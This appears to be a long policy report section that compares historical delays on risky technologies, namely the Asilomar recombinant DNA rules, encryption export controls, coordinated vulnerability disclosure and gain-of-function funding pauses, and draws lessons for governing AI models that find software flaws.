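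The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board met in public twice a week through the autumn of 1976. At some meetings university researchers explained their plans, and at others supporters and opponents debated rival safety rules. The city council had threatened a complete ban if the board couldn't agree on acceptable rules. The board recommended allowing the work under somewhat tighter conditions than NIH required, with a five-member city biohazards committee and regular inspections. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed the proposals as an ordinance and lifted its moratorium.

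A city can regulate every laboratory within its limits, whoever pays for the research, so Cambridge's rules covered the local laboratories that NIH's did not. Aidinoff and Kaiser name six other cities, from Princeton to San Diego, where similar groups worked out local rules. They also think the long negotiation built trust that helped Cambridge become a center of the biotechnology industry. The extra rules didn't drive the industry away, but it is hard to know how much the trust contributed, because Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway.

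### The race to make insulin

Competition to make human insulin in bacteria soon tested the guidelines. People with diabetes depended on insulin from the pancreases of cattle and pigs, and bacteria carrying the human gene might make it more cheaply and in unlimited amounts. The competitors were a UCSF group led by William Rutter and Howard Goodman, a Harvard group led by Gilbert, and Genentech, a company Boyer had just founded with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson.

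The two university groups began with rats. They extracted messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene from which a cell makes a protein, and used an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. They then needed a plasmid to carry that DNA into bacteria. The UCSF group wanted to use pBR322, a new plasmid from Boyer's laboratory that was easier to work with than older ones.

In January 1977 the NIH committee provisionally approved the plasmid pBR322. The guidelines also required the NIH director to certify a plasmid before anyone could use it, and the committee wanted more data before that happened. Boyer phoned his laboratory from Miami with news of the approval, and someone there phoned Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich thought the approval meant he could use the plasmid, and he started work. According to Cook-Deegan, he learned at a laboratory meeting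 on 4 February that pBR322 wasn't certified, but the experiment continued. On 2 March he confirmed that he had cloned the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

Rutter discussed the problem with NIH's deputy director, and on 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria. NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Ullrich repeated the work with it, and the team announced its success on 23 May without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter for *Science* revealed the first attempt in September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that rivals were by then wondering how UCSF had moved so quickly under such strict rules, since the Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments.

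The rule had made Ullrich replace a safer plasmid, pBR322, with a riskier one. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322, in weakened bacteria, was among the safest systems available, and NIH certified it in July. The advisory committee met about four times a year, while the laboratories competed day by day. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. In a later patent case, a judge ruled that the UCSF researchers had knowingly used the uncertified plasmid and then misreported which one they used. An appeals court threw out the misconduct ruling in 1997 because the choice of plasmid made no difference to the patent.

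In 1978 the Harvard group got bacteria to make rat insulin and was ready to try the human gene. That required a P4 laboratory, and hardly any were available. Biogen, a new company that Gilbert advised, paid for him and three colleagues to spend a month working at Porton Down, a British military research center. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed the trip to less stringent British regulations, whereas Stern emphasizes the shortage of secure laboratories. The team had contaminated its material while preparing for the trip and discovered this too late to start again. Ullrich went to France that summer to work on human DNA at a site owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, but his samples became contaminated on the way.

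Genentech stayed in California. Its collaborators Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs, at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles, had improved on Khorana's method and could build a short gene from chemicals in weeks. The strict rules for human DNA covered only DNA taken from human cells, so a gene assembled from chemicals needed minimal precautions even if it made an identical protein. Genentech could therefore do its cloning in a leased warehouse. In August 1977 the partners had used a synthetic gene to make somatostatin, a hormone simpler than insulin and the first human protein produced in bacteria. They produced human insulin on 24 August 1978.

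There was a reason for this apparent loophole. The Asilomar organizers had worried that DNA from warm-blooded animals might carry hidden viruses able to infect people. A chemist who assembles a gene piece by piece knows exactly what is in it, so the rule pushed the work toward a method that avoided this danger. The rule did not delay human insulin itself, and nobody at Asilomar had tried to delay it.

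The containment rules handicapped both university groups, but they may not be why the groups lost the race. Stern gives more weight to the fact that Genentech concentrated on a single product, while the professors also had students to train and broader scientific questions to answer. He thinks Ullrich would have lost even if the French experiments had worked, and that Harvard might have finished at about the same time as Genentech. Eli Lilly then took the product through the ordinary drug approval process and, by Stern's dates, began selling it in 1983.

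### Firms and Congress

NIH had no authority over companies that didn't take its money, but they followed the guidelines anyway. Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily sent their plans to the NIH committee, and Grace concludes that industry kept to the rules more carefully than most universities did, because it had more money to spend on safety and strong reasons to avoid trouble. But the rules could lag behind what companies wanted to do. Johnson, writing about Eli Lilly's insulin in *Science*, acknowledged that work on it began before federal guidelines for large-scale production existed.

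Many people expected Congress to close the gap. Two bills were already before Congress in March 1977, when protesters sang "We shall not be cloned" at a public meeting held by the National Academy of Sciences. Fourteen more bills followed over the next few years. Norman Latker, a government patent lawyer, warned universities in *Letter from Norman J. Latker to Holders of HEW Institutional Patent Agreements* that the legislation would affect all research plans in the field, even those without federal funding. None of the bills became law.

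Cook-Deegan gives several reasons. The NIH committee was already operating and adding members from outside science. Biologists had shown that different species of bacteria exchange genes in nature, which made laboratory splicing seem less alien. The cloning of the insulin gene drew attention to the benefits, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. Ullrich's first experiment took place just as Congress was deciding whether scientists could police themselves. Cook-Deegan thinks Congress might have acted differently if news of the experiment had come out that spring.

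A funder can enforce its rules on researchers who need its money. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without telling them what it was. His university's review board was about to reject the experiment. Although he had gone abroad, NIH ended several of his grants and required him to attach the report on his misconduct to new applications for three years. NIH would have had less power over a privately funded doctor.

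### Loosening the rules

NIH began revising the guidelines in 1978, relaxed them quickly in the early 1980s, and by about 1982 had left most of the remaining oversight to local institutions. It did so mainly because the feared organisms hadn't appeared, but also because scientists had tested the weakened bacteria and learned more about how genes move in nature. The weakened strains were tougher than their designers had believed, according to Grace, but by then the DNA scientists were putting into them seemed much less dangerous.

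NIH could have loosened the rules sooner. Walters thinks the worst fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they came with no clear process for revision, so people who proposed changes could seem to be breaking a promise. Early in 1979 Singer, who had helped to raise the alarm, complained that the committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency. Fredrickson saw a deeper problem in the decisions made at Asilomar, which was that limits on experiments also limited the research that could have shown whether the experiments were dangerous.

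In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organizers wanted to make the remaining rules voluntary. Fredrickson instead kept the committee and relaxed the rules further. Walters estimates that the episode delayed research by two or three years at most. He considers that delay reasonable given how little anyone knew in 1974, though he served on the committee and isn't neutral.

### Restraint or self-protection

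Admirers of Asilomar credit the scientists with noticing a possible danger in their own work, telling the public, and stopping until they had agreed on precautions. Berg thought this openness earned scientists the public's trust, which they would have lost if someone else had raised the alarm. Biologists have since taken the same approach to other disputed techniques, including editing human embryos.

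Critics focus on who attended the meeting and what it left out. The organizers kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Berg and Baltimore say the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. Blue and Hogan criticize that restriction in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024). They draw on Benjamin Hurlbut, who argues that citizens should help decide what a technology is for, instead of letting its makers define the risks and tell them when to worry. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff have proposed new international institutions to bring a wider range of views into such decisions. Blue and Hogan see the same pattern in the AI principles that the Future of Life Institute drew up at Asilomar in 2017 and in its 2023 letter asking for a pause.

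Both sides accept that many participants wanted to keep legislators out. A self-interested motive can still produce good safety rules, but the narrow agenda caused practical problems. The historian Sheldon Krimsky complained that participants concentrated on the experiments they wanted to do and ignored commercial uses. Within about three years, companies were paying for all three insulin projects. The Cambridge case also weakens the argument that such matters are too technical for outsiders, because a board of mostly lay people learned the subject in a few months and wrote rules that scientists could work under. When veterans of Asilomar met again in 2000, they concluded that their model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because so many scientists now had money at stake.

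### What Grace inferred for AI

Grace chose Asilomar to test a common doubt about AI safety, that people rarely prepare well for a danger nobody has yet seen. As with AI, the danger was new and hard to estimate, most of the precautions would be useful only if it was real, and scientists couldn't safely learn by trial and error. There were two large differences. Many eminent biologists shared the concern from the start, and they worried about experiments they could do immediately, while in 2015 most work on AI risk looked at least fifteen years ahead. The second has mostly disappeared, since the US government restricted AI models in 2026 for what they could already do.

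She concluded that informal pressure among colleagues can stop research, at least for a while, and that scientists will sometimes act on a danger they consider improbable. She was less sure they would have stopped for long. Berg, Watson and Singer noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Some participants believed nobody should ever restrict science, and almost everyone wanted to get back to work.

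The absence of a disaster also does not show that the precautions would have prevented one. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and safety rules that halve the chance of escape. These rules would prevent half the stomach aches if that were all an escape caused, but if a single escape could destroy civilization, they would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

Grace also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that a similar agreement would be harder to reach now because scientific fields are larger and commercial competition is stronger. The cooperation of Genentech and Eli Lilly is weak evidence against his view, because the safety rules and reviews they accepted let their work continue. That is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than keeping a finished product off the market while its rivals catch up.

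## Encryption and software flaws: delaying the spread of information, 1977 to today

Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it. American officials spent about fifty years trying to keep strong encryption from spreading, even though using it takes only a computer and a copy of the program. Gene splicing in the 1970s, by contrast, took a laboratory, living bacteria and usually a federal grant, and each gave somebody a way to hold up the work. Security researchers later settled on a more modest delay called coordinated disclosure, which keeps a software flaw secret for a few weeks or months.

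### A warning about a conference

Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside governments used serious encryption. Then academics, including Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. It now protects most online purchases, but at the time it worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government.

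In 1977 an NSA employee told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law by presenting their work at a conference. The warning was unofficial, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the presentation went ahead. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application and tried unsuccessfully to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding cryptography research.

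After bad press and hearings in Congress, the NSA started talking to academics. It hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on research and publication. The committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for an opinion before publishing them.

Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call the government's attempt to control research a dramatic failure. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the think tank RAND, is kinder about this period. He thinks the talks won academics' agreement that the government had a legitimate interest, and that the controls worked until that agreement wore away. The two accounts are compatible, since the NSA got to see papers early but gained no power to stop them. (Diffie helped invent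 the technology and later worked for Sun Microsystems, a company with an interest in exporting it.)

### Forty bits

Officials could still control products. The United States classed all encryption as a munition, whatever its purpose. An exporter needed an individual licence naming the final customer, whom a company selling through dealers often couldn't identify. Approval took weeks or months. For civilian goods with some military use, export officials consider whether the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere. The munitions law had no such test, as Diffie and Landau point out, so officials could refuse a licence without considering whether there was any follower lag to exploit.

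In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department agreed with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software, on faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and a bit is a binary digit, 0 or 1. If the system is well designed, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

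A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. By the late 1990s customers expected 128-bit keys, which have about 3 × 10^26 times as many. A personal computer in 1992 could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in a month or so. Trying every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 26 trillion trillion years.

A month of secrecy was too short to protect a company's product plans, let alone its personnel records. But the NSA probably wasn't happy with 40-bit keys either. Its interception equipment had to select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, and even weak encryption would have made that much harder if a few percent of the world's messages had used it.

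The export rule also weakened encryption inside the United States. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and building two versions that could work together was expensive. Selling Americans a stronger version would also have shown foreign customers that theirs was inferior. So many companies sold everyone the weak version, much as Anthropic shut out its American users along with foreign ones after the export letter of 2026. Diffie and Landau believe the government came to value this domestic effect at least as much as the foreign one, because Congress was unlikely to pass a law restricting encryption at home.

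### How the controls came apart

Around the time of the 40-bit deal, the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email program with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. MIT Press had meanwhile published the program's source code, the instructions as a programmer writes them, in a book set in a typeface that computers could easily scan. Anyone abroad could buy the book and rebuild the program. The government maintained that the same code needed a licence in electronic form, but it never claimed that it could stop the book.

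The controls were written on the assumption that an identifiable company made each product and could be held responsible for it. But open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, often comes from volunteers in many countries. If an American group published an operating system without encryption, foreign programmers could easily add it. European and Asian companies were also willing to sell the security features that American companies could not, and Vermeer cites some evidence that the American software industry lost market share as a result.

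Officials tried several compromises. In 1993 they proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system with a built-in way for the government to read messages, but few people adopted it. For 1997 and 1998 they offered to let companies export 56-bit products more freely if they promised to develop systems that would let the authorities recover keys. In September 1998 they allowed 56-bit exports more generally, two months after a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a 56-bit key in under three days.

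The government was also losing in court. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish the code of his encryption program, Snuffle, on the internet without a licence. Federal judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The government moved licensing of most encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department that December, and in August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations too. She put her order on hold during the appeal, which the government lost on 6 May 1999, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

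The appeals court withdrew that opinion on 30 September so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* recounts that the government announced new export rules before the judges could do so, and the rehearing never took place. Bernstein's victory therefore left no appeals ruling that bound other courts. Diffie and Landau think the government was delighted, because it had feared that the Supreme Court would strike down controls on source code altogether.

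Industry had more direct influence through Congress. From 1996 its allies there introduced bills to loosen the controls, and by 1999 one had passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. A National Research Council panel had concluded in 1996 that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances, so it was hard for officials to argue that the panel hadn't seen the secret evidence. Even the military had begun to want looser rules, because it hoped to save money by buying commercial software with good security.

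On 16 September 1999 Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, announced that the government would loosen export controls on encryption. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length no longer mattered much. A company could export a mass-market product after a single review, and could start shipping if it heard nothing for 30 days, although officials could ask for more time. Release was the default, as under the American drug law of 1938. People who put open-source code online only had to notify the government. Sales to foreign governments and sales of equipment for large communications networks stayed under tighter control.

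### What the delay was worth

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but conclude that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Much of that success was easy because few businesses wanted encryption for most of that time. The 1990s were a harder test of the controls. Vermeer judges that they "very likely limited" the global spread of strong encryption but that motivated users still obtained it. Nobody can say how many years the controls delayed that spread, since there is no record of what American companies would have sold without them.

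Still, the government had a reasonable case. An agency that scans huge volumes of ordinary messages benefits from every year in which most products have weak encryption, even if some careful people use PGP. The case was weaker for the targets officials talked about in public during the 1990s, because terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles had the strongest reasons to find a better program.

Dangerous AI capabilities have the same problem, because a few skilled attackers with a copied model could do a great deal of damage even if the general public took years to adopt it. A control that slows only mass-market adoption would therefore help less against cyberattacks than the encryption rules helped the NSA.

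The rules also left security holes that lasted long after 2000. When a browser connects to a website, the two agree on an encryption method. In the 1990s programmers added weak "export-grade" methods to their products to meet the American rules, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone who controls the connection tricks a vulnerable browser and a website into using an export-grade key, then breaks that key. Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of encrypted websites with browser-trusted certificates still accepted such keys when the attack became public. Only some visitors to these sites were at risk, because the attack did not work on every browser.

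Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described a related attack, Logjam, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Many websites relied on the same 512-bit number, so the researchers could do most of the calculation in advance. After a week of preparation, they could break a connection in about a minute. The attack worked on 7 percent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

### A deadline for repairs

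In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately reports a flaw to the software maker with enough detail for the maker to reproduce it. The maker confirms the flaw, works out which versions it affects, writes a fix called a patch, and checks that the patch doesn't break anything else. The maker then releases the patch and users install it, which can take anywhere from hours to years. If the waiting period ends before there is a patch, the researcher publishes anyway.

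Without a deadline, a software maker can keep postponing a fix, because repairs cost money and its customers don't know about the flaw. Those customers remain exposed to any attacker who has found it. But if the researcher publishes at once, every attacker can learn about the flaw before users can fix it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles reports between researchers and makers, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard. From 2021 it also gave users up to 30 more days to install a patch.

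*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) offers some evidence that publicity makes companies release patches faster. It uses records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a site that published flaws, to compare how quickly software makers released patches before and after a flaw became public. If a patch was still missing, disclosure made the maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release it at any given moment. For example, if the chance of release were normally 1 percent a day, half the flaws would have patches after about 69 days, but at 2.5 percent a day that would take about 27 days. Makers also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source developers were quicker than other makers.

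The comparison is observational, so the flaws that became public early may be ones that makers would have hurried to fix anyway. It also measures what makers do after publication, whereas a deadline should get them to finish beforehand. That seems plausible, since the FDA's reviewers rushed to meet their deadlines, but hurried programmers may likewise make more mistakes.

A variation on the earlier formula shows when the waiting period protects people. If the researcher will publish after D days and an attacker will find the flaw independently after R days, users have min(D, R) days to get and install a patch. R corresponds to the follower lag for AI models. Shortening D doesn't lengthen R, so a shorter deadline helps only if it gets the patch out sooner.

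If attackers have a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in any month, the flaw has a 94 percent chance of staying secret for three months. If their monthly chance is 20 percent, the flaw's chance of staying secret that long falls to 51 percent, so they would find about half of such flaws before a 90-day deadline. But publishing unpatched flaws after 30 days would also reveal to attackers the half that would have stayed secret until the deadline.

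### More flaws than people can fix

AI has probably shortened R a good deal. On CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known software flaws, language models' scores rose from under 20 percent at the start of 2025 to over 85 percent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If one company's model can find a flaw, another's often can too. In a 2026 case described in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim had arranged for Linux distributors to have five days to prepare patches. Within hours, other people who had found the same class of flaw published it, before any distributor was ready. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

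The number of reports has also grown. Epoch AI found that 21 major software organizations together published more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June 2026 as in any month before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Part of the increase may have come from more people looking for flaws.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, where a project may depend on a few volunteers. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves the figures from May.

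| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the reports were too recent to expect a patch. Anthropic also sent 3,225 reports without an independent check, so some of those may be mistaken. Its models had found 37,966 possible flaws in all. Outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them and confirmed that 94 percent of those were real.

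*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is more critical. It traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 percent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two. When Anthropic's newer scanning service sent reports directly to curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, curl's maintainers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports and confirmed six, all of low severity. These figures are a good reason not to treat every finding as an emergency, but they are weaker evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic hasn't yet made public. Between September and November, the number of flaws that Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that other people find flaws while Anthropic's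 reports wait, though the rise was probably less sudden than it appears because Anthropic updates its records in batches.

In November 2026 both Google and Anthropic shortened their deadlines.

| Policy | Days from report to publication | Extra wait after a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to November 2026 | 90 | Up to 30 days |
| Project Zero, from 13 November 2026 | 90 | None |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | None |
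| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | None |
| Anthropic, reports before 2027 | 90 | 45 days before full details |
| Anthropic, reports from 1 January 2027 | 30 for high and critical severity, 45 for others | 30 days before full details |

Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that Project Zero dropped the extra wait before publishing a flaw's details because attackers can now use AI to compare a program before and after a patch and work out the flaw almost at once. Withholding the details mostly gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) only shortens the wait, presumably because some attackers will still need longer to work out the flaw.

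The two also disagree about whether the deadline should depend on a flaw's severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how soon an attacker will find it, so all the flaws her team reports should have the same deadline. Anthropic gives makers less time to fix the worst flaws. When maintainers have more reports than they can handle, Anthropic's approach helps them see what to fix first. Project Zero needs this less because it reports only substantial flaws.

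Software makers warned Project Zero against shortening the deadline too quickly. If a company believes it can't meet a deadline, it may stop trying, or it may neglect a worse flaw that has no deadline. Project Zero therefore phased in the change. Anthropic admits that it left some serious flaws unpublished past its own 90-day deadline, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a deadline puts much less pressure on makers if they expect the researcher to extend it.

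### The two kinds of delay in AI

The encryption controls tried to keep foreigners from getting a capability, with no date or test for ending the controls. They weakened as other people wrote similar programs. Disclosure periods assume that attackers will eventually learn about a flaw, so they give defenders time to repair it first. This kind of delay still works when others catch up, provided that defenders have finished the repairs by then.

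For a model that stays on its developer's servers, the right comparison depends on the reason for the delay. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, which worked like a disclosure period. But a model can keep finding new flaws after defenders patch the first ones, so somebody has to decide when they have had enough time. A government order that bars foreigners from using such a model is closer to the encryption rules. It should be easier to enforce, because customers never receive a copy. But like those rules, it will become less effective once a foreign company offers a similar model.

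The developer of an open-weight model can still give security partners a head start before releasing the file, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. After that, the model is in the same position as PGP. A government that wanted to stop publication would face foreign developers and probably a dispute like Bernstein's over whether the weights are speech. Vermeer warns against any policy that depends heavily on controlling who has software or model weights. He thinks governments do better at controlling physical things. AI gives them something physical to control that encryption didn't, since any office computer could run PGP but the most capable models need large numbers of specialized chips. Controlling chips will become less effective if dangerous models come to run on ordinary computers.

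## Gain-of-function research: repeated pauses and shifting definitions, 2011 to 2026

Experiments on dangerous viruses also depend on physical facilities, in this case secure laboratories, and most American university scientists who work in them rely on federal grants. Since 2014 the US government has twice halted gain-of-function research by pausing grants. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, but in this debate it usually means experiments that may make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. The first pause lasted 38 months. The second began in May 2025, and NIH still listed projects as paused in late November 2026.

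### Two papers on bird flu

People occasionally catch H5N1, a type of bird flu, from infected poultry. Roughly half of the known human cases have been fatal and almost nobody has immunity, according to *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026). The true death rate is probably lower, because doctors are more likely to test people who are very ill. H5N1 hasn't caused a pandemic because it doesn't spread efficiently between people. It had infected people on and off since 1997, and by 2011 some virologists doubted that it could ever evolve to spread efficiently between them.

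Two groups used ferrets, which catch and pass on flu much as people do, to test whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NIH helped fund both. If the virus could adapt, governments would have a stronger reason to cull infected poultry and stockpile vaccines, and scientists monitoring outbreaks would know which genetic changes to look for.

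Both groups produced viruses that spread between ferrets through the air. This took only a handful of mutations, according to *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution on dangerous biological data. To answer their question, the scientists had made the kind of virus they were worried about, which an accident might release or somebody hostile might recreate using the papers. Early reports suggested that the new viruses were as deadly as ordinary H5N1. It later emerged that the ferrets that caught them through the air had survived, although ferrets are only a rough guide to the effects in people.

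The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, what to do about the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the full methods. Officials were supposed to send the details privately to people who needed them, but they never found a practical way to do it. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication after a delay. In March the board read revised versions and recommended publishing the methods too, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

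The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal, much as American officials had once required licences to export encryption code. He applied under protest and received one. Kawaoka's paper came out in May and Fouchier's in June, so the dispute delayed publication of the full methods by about half a year. Fouchier had already described his main result at a conference in September 2011, so other virologists knew that the experiment could succeed.

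### Sixty days that lasted a year

On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop any experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. As in 1974, the people who agreed to wait were those best able to do the experiments. They wanted to allow time for an international discussion of the risks and benefits of the work.

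The researchers had set an end date without saying what the discussion had to achieve by then. After 60 days governments were still arguing about safety rules, so the researchers extended the pause without setting a new end date. They ended it on 23 January 2013, after 369 days, but only for countries that had decided how to regulate the work. Scientists in the United States, or with American funding, had to keep waiting. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two policy documents a month later. Under one of them, federal health officials would fund this kind of H5N1 experiment only if it met several conditions, including that there was no safer way to answer the question.

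### Accidents without gain of function

In the summer of 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that colleagues thought they had killed. One of its flu laboratories had also sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1, and senior managers did not hear about it for weeks. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. Nobody became ill. Laboratory accidents were not limited to that summer. According to the podcast 80,000 Hours, the journalist Alison Young has been uncovering them at prestigious American laboratories for more than 15 years.

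Supporters of gain-of-function experiments had argued that the best laboratories could do them safely. These accidents happened at some of the best laboratories, although none involved a gain-of-function experiment. That July, a group that included Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, called on scientists to curtail work on new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had properly assessed the risks. A rival group replied that existing safeguards were adequate.

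### The funding pause of October 2014

On 17 October 2014 the White House and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paused new federal funding for certain experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. The pause covered experiments that could reasonably be expected to make one of these viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. It exempted tests on naturally occurring viruses unless those tests were likely to have the same effect.

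The government also asked scientists already doing such work to stop voluntarily, regardless of who funded it. Those with NIH grants had a strong reason to agree because they would need more money later. A laboratory with private or foreign funding could ignore the request.

The pause didn't require a new law, so it took effect at once, before officials had decided exactly which projects to stop. It affected 18 projects according to news reports that autumn, and 21 according to later reports. By the end of the pause, NIH had exempted 10 of the 21, five on flu and five on MERS.

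The MERS projects were stopped because they met the definition by making the virus more harmful to a mammal. Ordinary mice don't get MERS, so scientists had been adapting the virus to infect mice in order to test vaccines and drugs on them. There was no particular reason to think this made the virus more dangerous to people. NIH exempted these projects within about two months. The people running the other stopped projects had to wait for a new federal policy.

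The advisory board led the work on that policy. The National Academies held two public meetings, and a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, wrote a risk and benefit analysis of about 1,000 pages. In May 2016 the board concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. HHS adopted a review process based on that guidance on 19 December, and NIH ended the pause the same day. The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) described the process as an extra layer of review before a final funding decision.

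The 38-month pause could end only once the government finished its own policy, a condition scientists could do nothing to meet. Half of the pause came after the advisory board had given its advice.

### Why the new reviewers had so little to do

The 2017 process applied to enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. "Enhanced" meant that someone had made the pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. If NIH thought a proposal might create or use such a pathogen, it sent the proposal to a panel at HHS, which considered the risks, the benefits and any safer alternatives.

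In the first five years, the panel reviewed three projects. Two came from the laboratories of Kawaoka and Fouchier. HHS approved both without announcing it, and the public learned of the approvals from *Science* in February 2019.

The definition partly explains the low number. It excluded viruses that spread easily but caused mild illness, and altered viruses that nobody expected to spread among people. The policy also exempted surveillance and vaccine development. The panel could review only what NIH sent it, and GAO, Congress's auditors, found in 2023 that HHS had never set a clear standard for when an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to create such a pathogen.

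Three reviews might mean that scientists were proposing very few dangerous experiments, or that NIH was overlooking them. Some scientists may also have avoided proposing work they thought would get stuck in review. Nobody published the borderline proposals that NIH decided not to send for review, so outsiders couldn't tell which explanation mattered most.

Whether the earlier pause applied to a project could depend on one judgment. In 2016 NIH staff warned the EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that used an NIH grant to support coronavirus research in Wuhan, that some of its plans might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the bat viruses it wanted to modify had never been shown to infect people. NIH accepted this on the condition that the scientists stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed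 to promptly report an experiment in which a modified virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth denied breaking the condition.

Politicians and scientists argued for years about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. The answer depends on the definition. NIH had funded such research if the term covers any experiment that strengthens a virus, but it maintained that it had not under the narrower definition in its own policy.

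### COVID-19 and the policy of 2024

The argument mattered so much because some people thought the COVID-19 virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The bat viruses in the American-funded studies were only distantly related to the COVID-19 virus, according to *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The book chapter *Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites a 2024 survey in which most experts thought the pandemic probably had a natural origin, while about a fifth put the chance of some other origin above 50 percent. An uncertain origin can still be a good reason to supervise laboratories more carefully, because it means a laboratory accident on this scale is plausible.

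In May 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy. One category covered specified experiments on listed dangerous agents, and another covered pathogens that scientists had altered in ways that increased their pandemic potential. More studies would need special review than before, but the rules were narrower than those proposed the previous year.

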